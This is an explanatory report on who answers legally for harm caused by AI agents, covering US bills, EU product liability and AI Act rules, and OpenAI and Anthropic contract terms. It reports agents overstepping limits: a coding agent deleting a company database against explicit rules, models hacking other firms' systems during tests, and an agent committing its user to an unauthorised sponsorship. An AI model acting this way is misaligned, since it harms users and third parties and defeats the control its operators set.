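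Open weights are harder to fit into this view because the developer can't correct or switch off downloaded copies. The institute would still make a developer strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from a released model, or from modified versions of it, for five years. Supporters can argue that a developer should be most careful before a step it can't reverse. Such liability would probably lead to fewer open releases. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report (葉, 2026), reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that these models strengthen defences and transparency. It also notes that users can strip out such a model's safety restrictions.

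Weil thinks liability could cover some harms from open-weight models but not others. If terrorists built a bioweapon with a modified version of Meta's Llama 4, he thinks Meta could plausibly be liable. But if Chinese developers learned from Llama 4, and OpenAI then felt pressure to hurry and released something harmful, no court would hold Meta liable for that harm. He concludes that open releases may need some direct regulation.

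A criminal's use of a model raises a similar dispute. The Fulcrum describes a federal policy framework under which developers would not answer for misuse by third parties, and Congress would avoid open-ended liability. This is close to Ferguson's argument about pencils and printers. LawAI, a research institute, took the opposite view, telling US senators that existing law will do too little to deter malicious misuse. The person who misuses a model may be impossible to find or have no money, while the developer can add safeguards for everyone. Under the AI LEAD Act, an earlier Senate bill, developers would answer for harm their systems cause, and deployers would become liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary.

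### The White House and Congress

The Trump administration also wants developers to answer, but under current law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law works better than new rules. On 9 October the White House's AI task force added that companies must disclose incidents immediately and remedy the harm. It did not specify what would happen if they failed to (Eastland, 2026, *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

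Bessent's words come close to describing strict liability, but existing American law often requires more than proof that a developer built the system. Courts have few precedents on how careful developers must be or who pays when an agent acts on its own, and California's suit against OpenAI may supply one. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) examines whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a hacking statute that requires intent, can apply to a company whose models break into other firms' systems without human instruction, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's did during tests. Weil warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes three legal changes to close such gaps. Weil agrees with the administration that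 liability should be the main safeguard, but disagrees that the law is ready for it.

A Senate subcommittee discussed the problem on 30 September 2026. Its chairman, the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, argued that AI agents are products and that people who make them recklessly should be responsible for the damage. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that this put him at odds with much of his party. The Republicans Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to keep up with China, while Democrats concentrated on mandatory safety standards. The worry about China is also a difficulty for Weil, who accepts that American liability law can't by itself stop development from moving to countries with weaker rules, and that a treaty on enforcing foreign judgments may not be feasible.

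Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told the senators that state tort law and the FTC's powers could already support civil cases. According to LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, Ohm also suggested letting consumers sue developers and deployers under the hacking statute, with strict liability for deaths and serious injuries from AI cyber incidents. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, recommended preserving the reasoning that agents write out as they work. He wanted this for safety monitoring, but such records could also help an injured person prove what caused the harm.

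The next day Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would amend the hacking statute so that developers and operators of agents could face civil and criminal liability. The test for developers in 葉's summary is closer to negligence than to the "reckless" design Hawley had spoken of beforehand. A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. An operator would be liable only if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases. Murphy said executives might go to prison.

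Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, went further on 7 October with a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm their agents cause. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

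| | White House position | AI Agent Accountability Act | CLAIM Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Developers, so far as existing law reaches them | Developers and operators of agents | Developers |
| For what | Harms that existing law covers | Hacking by agents | Harm that agents cause to third parties |
| Standard | Depends on the claim: intent, negligence or a product defect | Developers: no reasonable safeguards, and actual or expected knowledge of hacking ability. Operators: knowledge that the agent would act recklessly | Strict liability |
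| Status | Policy preference | Announced 1 October 2026; not law | Discussion draft of 7 October 2026; not law |

News reports disagree on whether senators have introduced the Senate bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that they had, while LaCasse wrote that they had announced plans to. Any bill that the present Congress does not pass lapses when its term ends on 3 January 2027. On 2 December 2026, Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, still found essential gaps in liability for agents, especially for model developers.

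The two proposals would treat Alice's case differently. Her assistant hacked a cloud server to get her into a class, although everyone involved had taken reasonable care. The developer would probably owe nothing under the Hawley-Murphy bill, because its safeguards were reasonable, but it would have to pay under Trahan's draft. The clinic's patient might also have a claim under Trahan's draft, but not under the Hawley-Murphy bill, which is about hacking. Neither proposal appears to change the cap in the developer's contracts, so the customers in the invented example would still bear $18.8 million of their own losses.

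## The view that each party should answer for what it controls

PocketOS lost its database because of the model's behaviour, the company's own handling of a token and the cloud provider's lack of a confirmation step. Changing any one of these would have saved the data. People who want to divide responsibility would have the developer answer for the model, whoever built the surrounding software answer for that software, and the organisation using the system answer for the permissions it granted and how it used them.

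The argument is mainly about incentives. If only the developer had to pay, PocketOS would have less reason to guard its tokens, and if only PocketOS had to pay, the cloud provider would have less reason to add a confirmation step. In *Position*, Pan, Swaroop and colleagues base their account of liability for agents on who is best able to prevent the harm and what reasonable care requires. In the PocketOS case, three companies could have prevented the harm.

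Under AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law leaves open how those companies should split the cost.

### Finding the step where the system left its task

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes a method for splitting it. A court would go through the interaction log, a timestamped record of instructions, tool calls, approvals and outputs, and look for the point where the system departed from the task someone had authorised. It would then ask four questions about the harmful step:

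1. Had a human set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of logged subgoals and tool calls connect that goal to the step?
3. Was the step within the system's declared abilities and the permissions it had?
4. Did the system cross a high-risk line without confirmation, for example by doing something irreversible or something that affected other people?

If a chain connects the human's goal to the agent's step, the human chose the goal and the agent chose how to pursue it. Yao compares the human to a client who hires an independent contractor and is usually not liable for the contractor's methods. Software can't pay damages, so liability goes to the firm that built or deployed the agent without limiting its methods. The user shares liability only if they controlled the methods or knowingly approved them.

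If there is no such chain, the agent has substituted a goal of its own. This is like an employee's "frolic", the legal term for abandoning the job to pursue private business, which ends the employer's liability. Yao would make the developer strictly liable for a design defect. Other rules apply when a person acts on the system's advice, as lawyers did when their court filings cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. A professional has to check such advice, and the developer has to show the advice's sources and how uncertain it is. A system that someone directs at every step is a tool, and ordinary product law covers it.

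In one of Yao's real cases, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Nobody had authorised the sponsorship, but it was a means to the goal he had set, so the contractor comparison applies. A court would ask whether the agent's builder had set a spending limit or required approval for large commitments.

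The clinic's forty cancellations can show how the method applies when there are several causes. Suppose patients wrote messages like "I can't do Monday before ten", and the assistant treated them as cancellations.

| Cause | Who controlled it | What could have stopped the harm |
|---|---|---|
| The model misread the messages | Developer | Better testing and retraining |
| The software cancelled without asking the patient to confirm | Integrator | A confirmation message |
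| The clinic had switched off the daily list of changes | Clinic | A receptionist reading the list |

The clinic had set the goal of dealing with patients' messages and had given the assistant permission to cancel appointments. The log links each message to the conclusion that the patient wanted to cancel, and that conclusion to the cancellation, so there is a chain even though it starts with a misreading. But the assistant cancelled medical appointments without checking with the patients, which crosses a high-risk line. Most of the liability would therefore fall on the integrator, which built the assistant without a confirmation step, and the clinic would bear a share if it understood the risk of switching off the list. If the assistant had cancelled appointments to save computing costs, with no message from any patient, a court would apply the strict rule for substituted goals.

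The method is less helpful for the misreading itself. Yao usually treats the agent's builder as a single developer, so it is unclear how the integrator and the company that trained the model should divide their share of the responsibility. The four questions also don't produce percentages, so a court would still have to estimate them.

Yao also proposes a standard of care for agents. They should ask for confirmation before high-risk actions, show sources and uncertainty, check regularly that they are still pursuing the user's goal, and keep logs that reveal tampering. This is the most practical part of the proposal, because a judge can check whether a system has these features without understanding the model. Meeting the standard would mainly require changes to the software around the model. Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework against court decisions and that users may come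 to approve everything out of habit. Another difficulty is that an agent's stated subgoals are themselves model output and may not accurately explain why it acted.

Courts may not accept the comparisons with contractors and employees either. According to Solicitors Journal, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks vicarious liability is hard to apply directly to AI systems, although an employer may be liable when a human employee causes harm by using one.

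### The EU's revised product liability rules

The EU has written part of this view into law. Its revised Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. (A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December.) Liability is strict, so an injured person only has to show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this defect caused her harm.

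The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) covers software, whether downloaded or provided as a cloud service. Its preamble explicitly mentions AI systems and treats their providers as manufacturers. It also says that information, such as an e-book, is not a product. If the clinic's assistant wrongly told a patient that she could eat before an operation, its supplier might argue that the answer was only information, and courts will have to decide whether that argument works.

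An integrator that sells the assistant under its own name is a manufacturer. The definition also includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, so a clinic that builds the assistant itself may be a manufacturer. But in *Neue Produkthaftung*, an Austrian communications consultant's guide for small firms, Januschewsky (2026) concludes that a tax adviser who drafts letters with a finished tool, ChatGPT, does not become one.

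The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the manufacturer that built it into the product. A model that an integrator connects to its assistant seems to be a component, even if it runs on the developer's computers. The developer can escape liability by proving that the defect came from the assistant's design or from the integrator's instructions. In the clinic's case, this defense might excuse the developer for the missing confirmation message, but not for the misreading.

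Responsibility can also move when someone changes the product. A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as the manufacturer of the modified version. A modification is substantial if, for example, it gives the product a purpose the original manufacturer had not foreseen and increases the risk. A company that retrained a general chatbot to recommend drug doses would probably qualify, though it would not answer for defects in parts its changes didn't affect. The original manufacturer stays responsible for faulty updates, and for failing to supply necessary safety updates, as long as the product is under its control. The developer of a closed model usually keeps that control, but a developer that lets others download its model's weights may not.

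Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. If an integrator builds an exempt model into a product it sells, the integrator, not the model's maker, answers for the model's defects. Software doesn't qualify for the exemption just because it is free of charge, since companies also give products away as part of their business. Januschewsky tentatively expects the business context to matter more than the price. Open weights from a commercial lab may therefore fall under the directive, and their licence terms could matter too.

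The rules on evidence help the patient when she can't see the logs. Once she has made her claim plausible, a court can order the company she is suing to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely, and she need not explain how the AI works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. But the disclosure rule covers only the parties to the case, so if the calendar supplier isn't one of them, national law determines whether she can get its files.

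A manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This weakens the incentive that Weil wanted strict liability to create, but only for defects that nobody could have found. The defence doesn't cover a known defect that nobody knows how to fix, such as language models sometimes misreading messages.

No contract can limit what a manufacturer owes the injured person, and member states may not cap the amount either. The integrator's liability cap would still bind the clinic, but it would not protect the integrator against a claim by the patient.

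The directive compensates only natural persons, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and any data used for professional purposes. PocketOS therefore could not claim for its database, and the clinic could not claim for lost revenue. The patient could claim wages she lost through her injury, but a person whose agent only wasted their money could not claim anything. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes this point about JPMorgan, which makes the client bear losses caused by its AI agent.

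People with such losses have to rely on contract, negligence or other national rules. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have addressed some of these claims. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps its withdrawal left and the case for new rules. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Benifei's colleagues disagree about bringing the withdrawn rules back.

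Many member states will miss the 9 December deadline for writing the directive into national law. Less than four months before the deadline, a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany passed its law on 8 October, which Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, describes as the country's first comprehensive reform of product liability since 1989. At least four states have therefore finished, and others may have done so during the autumn. Austria still had only a ministry draft on 4 December, according to Januschewsky.

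The delay matters because a directive doesn't by itself create duties between private parties. In a state that is late to adopt the directive, the patient would have to sue under the old national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. The national versions will also differ somewhat. Reed Smith notes that Finland will not allow the defence for undiscoverable defects, while Germany keeps it.

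### Who does what under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides duties in a similar way, though it is meant to prevent harm and does not compensate anyone. The term "provider" covers a company that develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Providers of general-purpose models must document their models and tell firms that build on them what the models can and cannot do. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also evaluate and reduce that risk, secure the model and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine model providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

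A voluntary code of practice also divides responsibility for systemic risk within each company that signs it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles the company must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring how it is managed, and providing assurance.

Other duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide which emergency patients to treat first. The provider has to manage risks, build in logging and human oversight, and write instructions for use. The deployer has to follow those instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. A booking assistant would not normally be high-risk.

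An integrator that builds a high-risk system and sells it under its own name is the system's provider from the start. Under Article 25, a company that takes over a system someone else has already put on the market becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If the clinic began using its booking assistant to rank emergency patients, the clinic would become the provider and take on all of a provider's duties. The original provider would have to give the clinic the necessary information and technical access, unless the original provider had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts to agree in writing on information and access.

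Most of this is not yet in force for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The duties of general-purpose model providers continue to apply.

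The postponement also affects injured people. Under the Product Liability Directive, courts presume a product is defective if it lacks logging that the law requires. Claimants can't rely on the AI Act's logging requirement for this until it applies.

### Several agents and no record

Dividing responsibility works only if someone can establish which part failed. Otherwise each supplier blames the next, as CoSAI describes, and the problem gets worse when one agent passes work to others.

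Suppose the clinic's assistant sends a message in Portuguese to another company's translation agent, which sends the dates to a third company's agent to interpret. The patient loses her appointment, although each agent's output looks reasonable by itself. Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, argues that existing rules fit such systems badly. The law on components rests on the assumption that somebody chose the parts, but here the first agent chose them while it was running. The clinic may not even know the other two were involved. Without a record of what passed between the agents, the patient can't show which company's agent caused the harm, and a court has no basis for dividing the fault. AB 316 does not settle which of the companies should answer.

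Gabison and Xian suggest that American negligence law offers some help. A court could ask whether the clinic selected the first agent with reasonable care and properly supervised that agent's choice of others. This at least gives the patient a defendant she can identify, but it is hard to say what reasonable supervision would mean for a clinic that can't see the other agents.

Sharing liability can also weaken incentives when everyone knows the cause. Suppose the clinic's patients face a 1 per cent chance each year of a €150,000 injury, an expected loss of €1,500 a year. The integrator could prevent the injury by adding a confirmation message, at a cost of €600 a year. If it had to pay for the whole injury, it would add the message. If it expected to pay only a third, the message would save it €500 a year, less than the message costs, so it would leave it out. Courts can avoid this by dividing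 the cost of the injury according to fault. If the developer and the clinic had taken reasonable care, the integrator would pay for the whole injury and would have a reason to add the message.

### Joint liability, better records and claims between suppliers

Defenders of divided responsibility can reply that the patient doesn't have to wait for the companies to settle their shares. Under the Product Liability Directive, companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, so she can recover the full amount from any of them. The directive also doesn't reduce their liability when someone else, such as the clinic, contributed to the harm.

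Suppose a court assigned 50 per cent of the liability for a patient's €150,000 injury to the integrator, 30 per cent to the developer and 20 per cent to the clinic. If each owed only its own share and the integrator were bankrupt, the patient would lose €75,000. Under joint liability she can collect the full €150,000 from the developer, which then bears the risk that the integrator can't repay its share. That is hard on a developer responsible for less than a third of the harm, but the developer is better able to absorb the loss than she is. Joint liability doesn't help her, though, if she can't show that any particular company's product was defective.

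Holding each party responsible for what it controls requires records. Srinivasan would make companies log every handoff between agents and give each agent a verifiable identity that leads back to its developer. Legislators would decide in advance how to divide liability. One option is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless that developer proves otherwise. Much of the technology already exists. The open-source project OpenTelemetry has published a common format for recording what agents do, and the US standards agency NIST is working on agent identity. Srinivasan objects that no law requires companies to use this technology.

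Yao would also have courts count missing or selective logs against whoever controlled the logging. This would give companies a reason to keep records that might incriminate them, but it would work only if it were clear who should have kept the log. With three companies' agents involved, the presumption against the coordinating agent's developer looks more useful, because the patient would have one company to sue and that company would have a strong reason to demand records from the others.

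After paying the patient, a company can try to recover the other companies' shares of the compensation. The directive leaves the details to national law, except that a manufacturer can agree in advance not to claim against a small software maker whose software it builds into its product. The ban on limiting liability protects only the injured person, so businesses can still cap their liability to each other.

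As a result, how much each company finally pays may depend on whom the patient sues. If she sues the developer, it pays €150,000 and can seek to recover everything except its own €45,000 share. If she sues the integrator, and the developer's contract with the integrator caps claims at €24,000, the integrator can recover only that much from the developer and must pay the other €21,000 itself. The developer, the only one of the three that can retrain the model, then pays about half of its share.

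## What contracts for closed models promise

OpenAI and Anthropic both use contract caps like the one in the hypothetical example that left an integrator paying part of a developer's share. Suppose the clinic buys a closed model directly from one of them for £2,000 a month and accepts the vendor's standard terms. Those terms largely determine what the clinic can recover after the forty cancellations.

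OpenAI's current Services Agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms. ConductAtlas had recorded no substantive change by late October. The agreement's main clauses are nearly identical to those in the May 2025 edition and in the version that OpenAI agreed on 30 April 2026 with the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency. The table compares OpenAI's ordinary business terms with Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*.

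| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | The service will match its documentation in all material respects | None about quality |
| Accuracy | No guarantee; the customer evaluates output | No guarantee; the customer evaluates output and warns its own users |
| Liability cap | What the customer paid in the 12 months before the event | Fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months |
| Exceptions to the cap | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities, unpaid fees | Indemnities |
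| Vendor's indemnity | Intellectual-property claims | Intellectual-property claims |
| Customer's indemnity | Claims about its applications, inputs, outputs or forbidden uses | Claims about its inputs or forbidden uses |
| Grounds for suspension | Legal requirement, breach of terms, security emergency | Legal bar, breach of terms, risk to the service, a material rise in costs, or a supplier cutting Anthropic off |
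| Notice of changes | An email if an update materially reduces what the service can do | 30 days for new terms; no clause on changes to the model |

### A wrong answer is rarely a breach

To claim under OpenAI's warranty, the clinic would have to show that the assistant's misreading contradicted the documentation. If the documentation warns that the model makes mistakes, a misreading doesn't contradict it. OpenAI also declines to guarantee that it will correct defects. Anthropic provides its service "as is", so the clinic would have no warranty of quality.

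Anthropic also requires customers to tell their own users not to rely on factual statements without independently checking them. The clinic would have to pass this warning on to patients, who may be able to check only by ringing the clinic. OpenAI adds in its *Service terms* (2026), last updated on 13 November, that it does not intend its services for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Booking appointments is neither diagnosis nor treatment, but telling a patient whether she may eat before an operation comes close.

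Even if the clinic finds a broken promise, a cap limits how much it can recover. The cap counts only past payments, so it is lowest for new customers. If the clinic has paid for three months, it can recover at most £6,000, compared with £24,000 after a full year.

The clinic may not recover even that much. Both vendors exclude indirect and consequential losses, meaning losses that a failure leads to but doesn't directly cause. Both give lost profits as an example, and Anthropic adds lost revenue and lost data. A vendor could argue that the clinic's payment to its patient is also an indirect loss, in which case the clinic would recover nothing. OpenAI doesn't apply this exclusion to gross negligence, wilful misconduct, or breaches of its security or confidentiality promises. Anthropic's standard terms have no such exceptions. However, both companies limit their liability only as far as the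 law allows, and many legal systems don't let a company exclude liability for deliberate wrongdoing.

The clinic would then have to pursue the claim in arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a court. Under OpenAI's terms, the two sides spend up to 60 days trying to settle, and whoever starts the arbitration pays all the filing fees. A British customer of Anthropic would go before a single arbitrator in Dublin. Many clinics would give up a claim worth at most £24,000, and perhaps nothing, before it reached an arbitrator.

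### What the indemnities cover

Both vendors make one promise without a cap. If someone sues a customer because the model's output infringed a copyright or other intellectual-property right, the vendor will defend the case and pay any judgment. This promise is valuable to a business that publishes what a model writes, because publishers and authors have brought large copyright claims against AI companies.

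OpenAI builds the promise in two layers. Its main agreement covers claims that the service itself infringes somebody's rights but excludes claims arising from "Customer Content", which includes the model's output. The OpenAI service terms then add the output back for API and Enterprise customers, with six exclusions. The protection disappears if the customer:

- knew, or should have known, that the output was likely to infringe
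- switched off or ignored OpenAI's citation, filtering or safety features
- modified the output or combined it with other products
- had no right to use the input
- faces a trademark claim over using the output in trade
- used output that came from a third party's offering

Anthropic has a similar list of exclusions, which includes combined products and adds the use of a patented invention that appears in an output. Its promise expressly covers the data it used to train the model.

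The second exclusion on OpenAI's list links payment to a technical safeguard. OpenAI has to pay for infringing output, so it has a reason to build filters, and customers have a reason to leave them on because they otherwise lose the indemnity. Liability is supposed to create incentives like these. But neither vendor makes a comparable promise about injuries, defamation, discrimination or deleted data. The indemnity could cover the clinic if the assistant copied its advice from someone else's leaflet, but it does not apply if the patient eats before her operation because the assistant said she could, and then sues the clinic.

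Customers also indemnify vendors. Under OpenAI's ordinary terms, the clinic must indemnify OpenAI against outsiders' claims related to the clinic's application or to the model's inputs and outputs. The cap does not apply to indemnities. So if the injured patient sues OpenAI instead of the clinic and wins £150,000, OpenAI can ask the clinic for the whole sum plus legal fees, whereas if she sues the clinic, it can ask OpenAI for £24,000 at most. An arbitrator might interpret the clause narrowly if OpenAI's carelessness caused the harm, but the wording has no exception for that.

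Anthropic asks its customers for a narrower indemnity, covering only claims about their inputs or about forbidden uses. The indemnity doesn't apply to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own violation of the law or breach of contract. But a patient's message to the assistant is an input, so Anthropic could argue that the indemnity covers a claim over a message the assistant misread.

A law that makes developers pay outsiders could leave developers' incentives unchanged if their customers must indemnify them. But a developer can recover only what the customer can pay, which would be little for a clinic with few assets.

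### Suspension and changes to the model

Both vendors can suspend the clinic's access. OpenAI may do so in a "security emergency", which it defines broadly enough to include use that could reasonably result in liability for OpenAI. It promises reasonable efforts to warn the customer, keep the suspension narrow and restore access once the customer has resolved the problem. Anthropic also promises reasonable efforts to give notice and resume service. But it may suspend a customer because serving that customer has become materially more expensive, and it accepts no liability for any loss a suspension causes. It can also end the contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason.

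These powers can prevent harm, because a developer that discovers a dangerous fault needs to stop the model quickly and might hesitate if it had to pay every customer for the interruption. The clinic therefore needs to keep a telephone line and a receptionist who knows the booking system, in case the model is stopped.

A change to the model can be more troublesome than a suspension, because the clinic may not notice it. If an OpenAI update materially reduces what the service can do, OpenAI emails the customer, who then has five business days to decide whether to leave, with 30 days' notice. An update that makes the model better at most tasks but slightly worse at reading patients' messages might not trigger this clause. The terms let the clinic leave but give it no right to have the old model back. Anthropic's terms have no comparable clause. A customer can get some stability by buying capacity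 on one fixed version of a model, called a snapshot, but only for as long as the vendor keeps that version running.

### Buying through a cloud company

A clinic can also buy Claude, Anthropic's model, through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, two cloud services that host models from several developers. The clinic then depends on a second company, with its own agreement and policies. In the service-specific terms attached to its *Commercial Terms of Service* for US government buyers, dated May 2025, Anthropic states that it is not responsible for these platforms and warns that a change to a platform may materially affect how the customer can use Claude. It also says that it has no technical access to the customer's content there.

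So if Bedrock goes down, the clinic has to turn to Amazon. If the model misreads messages, Anthropic's disclaimers still apply, and Anthropic can't look at the clinic's conversations to find out what happened. Buying through a cloud company does not extend what Anthropic promises about its model, even if the cloud company is bigger and richer.

Buying through a reseller can also add a way to lose the service. In the government terms, Anthropic reserves the right to cut off an agency if the reseller, Carahsoft, fails to pay Anthropic, even if the agency has paid its own bills on time.

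### OpenAI's clause on agents

OpenAI's service terms now have a separate section for "dots and related agentic features", meaning tools that OpenAI supplies to act for a user. Under these terms, users decide what access, authority and instructions to give the tools, and are responsible for what the tools do on their behalf. Users must set clear limits, supervise in proportion to what could go wrong, and review actions and communications. They are also responsible for purchases, and should promptly raise any errors with their bank or payment provider.

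Terms like OpenAI's make the deployer answerable by contract, based on the same argument that the deployer controls how the system is used. This suits cases like Sebastian Heyneman's, whose agent committed him to a sponsorship in Davos while he slept. He would have to settle the matter with the conference or his bank, and the agent's supplier could point out that he had not set a spending limit.

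The clause is harder to apply when an agent does something its user has forbidden, as when the coding agent at PocketOS deleted a database despite explicit safety rules. The user in such a case could argue that an agent defying their instructions was not acting "on your behalf". OpenAI could reply that the user chose what the agent could reach and failed to supervise it. The wording supports both arguments, and much may depend on whether the user could realistically have supervised the agent, which at PocketOS took about nine seconds to delete the database.

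A clinic that builds its own assistant on the API comes under the more general terms, which already make customers solely responsible for all use of the output.

### Uptime promises in numbers

Vendors are more willing to make measurable promises about whether the service responds. In a 30-day month, a 99.9 per cent availability target allows 43.2 minutes of downtime, and a 99.5 per cent target allows 3.6 hours. One six-hour outage would miss both targets, reducing availability to about 99.2 per cent.

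The terms a customer gets depend on the service tier it buys. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists a 99.9 per cent uptime SLA for every model available in Fast mode, which costs more per request than standard processing. It also lists speed targets for GPT-5.6 and older models, but not for any of the seven GPT-6 models on the list. The target for GPT-5.6 Sol is "99% > 80 tokens per second", where tokens are the short pieces of text that models produce one at a time.

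OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers* offers Enterprise customers 99.9 per cent uptime on capacity they buy in advance for at least 30 days. At the prices listed in July 2026, the smallest purchase for GPT-5.5 cost $750 a day, or $22,500 for the minimum period. The clinic's £2,000 a month would be far too little to buy it.

OpenAI measures speed by the median request in each five-minute interval, so almost half the requests in an interval can be slower than the target speed without the interval counting as a miss. A 30-day month has 8,640 intervals. If the 99 per cent refers to intervals, as it appears to, OpenAI could miss the target speed in 86 of them, about seven hours in all, and still meet the 99 per cent target.

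Paying for the faster tier does not guarantee compensation if it is slow. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* says only that eligible Enterprise agreements "may provide service credits" for missed speed targets. In a forum thread, *OpenAI "Priority" Tier SLA*, a customer complained that there was no way to check the promised speed. An OpenAI employee replied that whether a customer had a service-level agreement (SLA) for speed depended on their contract, and that these were typically limited to larger customers. The employee also said a dashboard was coming, and a later post links to one.

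Anthropic promises less in public. Its *Service tiers* lists "best-effort availability" for the standard tier, with no target. The Priority Tier has a target of 99.5 per cent availability, but Anthropic no longer sells it, and existing customers can't use it with several recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1.

### What a service credit is worth

Suppose the clinic has the invented SLA from earlier, with its 99.9 per cent target and 10 per cent credit, and the model is down for six hours on a Monday. Sixty patients who would each have booked a £50 appointment go elsewhere, and the clinic spends £250 on temporary staff.

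| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Lost bookings, 60 × £50 | £3,000 |
| Temporary staff | £250 |
| Total loss | £3,250 |
| Service credit, 10% of £2,000 | £200 |
| Loss after the credit | £3,050 |

The credit covers about 6 per cent of the loss. Even a full refund of the month's fee would leave the clinic £1,250 short. If the outage had lasted 40 minutes, the clinic would have received no credit.

The clinic may also have to ask for its £200. The *Service Level Agreement* of Sanity, an ordinary software company, requires customers to send a request that lists the date and time of each incident, with documents showing that the outage happened. If Sanity agrees, it deducts the credit from fees for the next renewal period and never pays cash. A customer who has decided not to renew can use the credit to extend the current subscription.

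Credits matter more to the vendor than to any one customer. An outage usually hits many customers at once, and if they all have the same credit schedule as the clinic and claim their credits, the vendor loses a tenth of that month's revenue from them. This gives it a reason to invest in spare computers and careful updates.

Wrong answers create no such cost, because an ordinary availability target measures only whether the service replied. Suppose the assistant sends the model 10,000 requests in a month. Five get no reply, and 300 get a prompt, fluent but wrong one. The service's availability is 99.95 per cent, and the vendor owes nothing. For the clinic, the five failures are less dangerous than the wrong answers, because the software can detect them and pass the patient to a receptionist.

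### The outage records for 2026

It is difficult to tell from public records whether these promises would have paid out in 2026. OpenAI's *System status* page showed 99.99 per cent uptime for its APIs and 99.91 per cent for ChatGPT from December 2025 to March 2026. Over four full months, the API figure would mean about 17 minutes of downtime.

*OpenAI API Outage History*, by the monitoring service Pingoru, draws on the same status page but gives a different impression of the following months. It counts the hours when OpenAI had at least one API incident open, whatever its severity.

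| Month in 2026 | Incidents | Hours with an incident open | Share of hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 13 | 53 | 7% |
| May | 15 | 81 | 11% |
| June | 13 | 392 | 54% |
| July | 12 | 301 | 40% |
| August | 3 | 11 | 1% |
| September | 10 | 41 | 6% |
| October (to about the 24th) | 13 | 57 | 10% |

An incident was open for about 19 per cent of the period. The API was not necessarily down for all of that time, because many incidents affect one feature or slow some requests, and a company may leave an incident open while it watches the repair. April and June had the same number of incidents, so June's total probably reflects a few that stayed open for a long time.

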